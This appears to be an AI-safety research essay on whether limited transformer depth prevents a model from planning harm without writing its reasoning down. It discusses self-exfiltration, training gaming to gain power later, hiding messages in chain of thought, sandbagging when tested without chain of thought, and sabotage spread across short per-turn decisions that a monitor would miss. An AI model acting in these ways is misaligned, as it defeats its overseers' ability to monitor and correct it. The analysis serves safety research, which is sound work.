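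The five-layer network cannot revise a plan after detecting why it fails. Suppose the best action is to go through a door, but the door is locked. A planner that works in rounds could detect the problem, add a step to fetch the key and evaluate the new plan. The five-layer network can choose "fetch the key, then open the door" only if that plan was among its original 1,000 candidates.

*Searching for Search* (2022) measures search in bits of optimization, where picking one solution from 2ᴺ possibilities takes N bits. One round with 1,000 candidates therefore provides about ten bits. Reaching 20 bits takes either a million candidates in one round or a second round of 1,000, which adds five layers. A 96-layer network has room for 19 rounds, or about 190 bits. A single round would need about 10⁵⁷ candidates to match that. This is the best case for depth because it assumes that each round can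 make a good choice before the later choices are known.

*Searching for Search* also points out that layers in a standard transformer do not share weights, so a network must relearn an evaluation procedure for each layer that uses it. This makes repeated rounds harder to learn, but it does not affect a wide search within one round, because all 1,000 positions use the same weights and the network has to learn its predictor and scorer only once. A looped transformer could reuse them in later rounds.

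### Heuristics with short searches

Training may also produce a mixture of search and heuristics. *Clarifying mesa optimization* compares a neural network to a chess grandmaster who has one second to choose a move. The grandmaster probably does not work through a tree of moves in that time, but years of slower analysis have shaped the patterns they recognize. On this view, current models probably already do some optimization in a messy, distributed way, and stronger models will do more of it, with no clear point at which a model starts to search.

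This position is harder to refute, because a mixture can contain almost any amount of search. But the post makes some specific predictions. One is that a language model will use different circuits to choose moves in chess and in Go, even though the same search algorithm could handle both. Another is that networks trained on the knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable items within a weight limit) will not rediscover the standard algorithms.

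One of those algorithms keeps a table of the best value for every weight limit and updates it for one item at a time. Each update can compute all its entries in parallel, so 20 items take 20 rounds however large the weight limit is. A reader of the post therefore expected that a network with enough layers might learn such a method. Finding either this table or a single search module for both chess and Go in a trained network would be evidence against the idea that learned optimization is always messy.

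### Whether dangerous plans need long reasoning

The important question for safety is whether a model can plan harm without writing the plan down. Sheffield and colleagues argue that many of the worst things a model might do need long serial reasoning. Their examples are starting an unauthorized copy of a model inside a company, performing well in training to gain power later, and plotting to disempower humanity. A model can consider many strategies in parallel, but they expect it would eventually have to develop one and improve it repeatedly. In a model of limited depth, that work would have to appear in the chain of thought.

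They accept that models can do some harmful things without much unwritten serial reasoning, but hope that many concerning actions are hard without it. In support, they cite the conjectured limits of bounded-depth circuits. Redwood Research adds that there are probably no good general ways to replace depth with modest amounts of width. Neither point shows that planning a particular kind of sabotage is hard without much unwritten serial reasoning.

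A model might also recall a harmful strategy instead of working it out. Redwood notes that a shallow model could learn skills from a deeper one that it could not have developed on its own, such as hiding messages in its chain of thought. Developers can also train a model to do several steps it used to write out within one forward pass, which leaves its measured depth unchanged. In Beren's terms, the search would already have happened and the model would only apply the result.

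### Short plans repeated at every turn

A more serious objection is that harmful behavior may not need a long plan. Even GPT-5.5's no-CoT horizon of about three minutes might be enough if the model makes a new plan at every turn. An agent may act hundreds of times during a task, and at each turn it can look for the action that best serves the same goal. Its weights do not change between turns, so its choices can be consistent even if it never writes the goal down.

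Chess networks can win long games by choosing each move in one forward pass. A reply under Beren's post makes a similar point about control systems, which rarely follow a long plan made in advance because small prediction errors soon make it unreliable. Instead, they plan again after each new observation.

Two hundred turns with three minutes of planning each add up to ten hours, but they are not equivalent to ten hours of continuous thought, because most of the unwritten planning is lost between turns. The agent's work can preserve some of it, though. A model that deliberately leaves a flaw in a program could recognize the flaw when it reads the code later, even if it never wrote down its plan to use it. A monitor would see every action and every line of code, but no explanation of the flaw's purpose.

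This undermines Sheffield and colleagues' argument more for some tasks than for others. Subtle sabotage of many separate pieces of code is easy to split into short decisions. A model may need long reasoning to arrive at the strategy of performing well in training to gain power later, but the resulting rule is simple. If training reinforces the rule, the model can apply it in every pass. Setting up an unauthorized copy is harder, because the model may have to prepare several innocent-looking actions that are useful only in combination. It could react to error messages one at a time, but planning those actions in advance requires a longer chain of reasoning.

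To reflect width, Redwood also proposes measuring the total computation a system does without passing through readable text. This measure increases in proportion to a model's computation, so it grows much faster than depth. Redwood intends it mainly for groups of agents that exchange internal vectors, and it does not show what a model can accomplish with the computation.

An experiment could test the two positions by giving an agent a long task and a harmful side goal in a controlled setting, with written reasoning allowed in only some trials. If the agent often achieved the side goal without written reasoning, even when that required coordinating many actions, the result would count against Sheffield and colleagues' argument. If it succeeded only with written reasoning, however many turns it had, the result would count against the idea that repeated short plans are enough. Failure without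 written reasoning would be harder to interpret than success, since Redwood warns that a model tested without a chain of thought may not be trying hard or may be underperforming on purpose.
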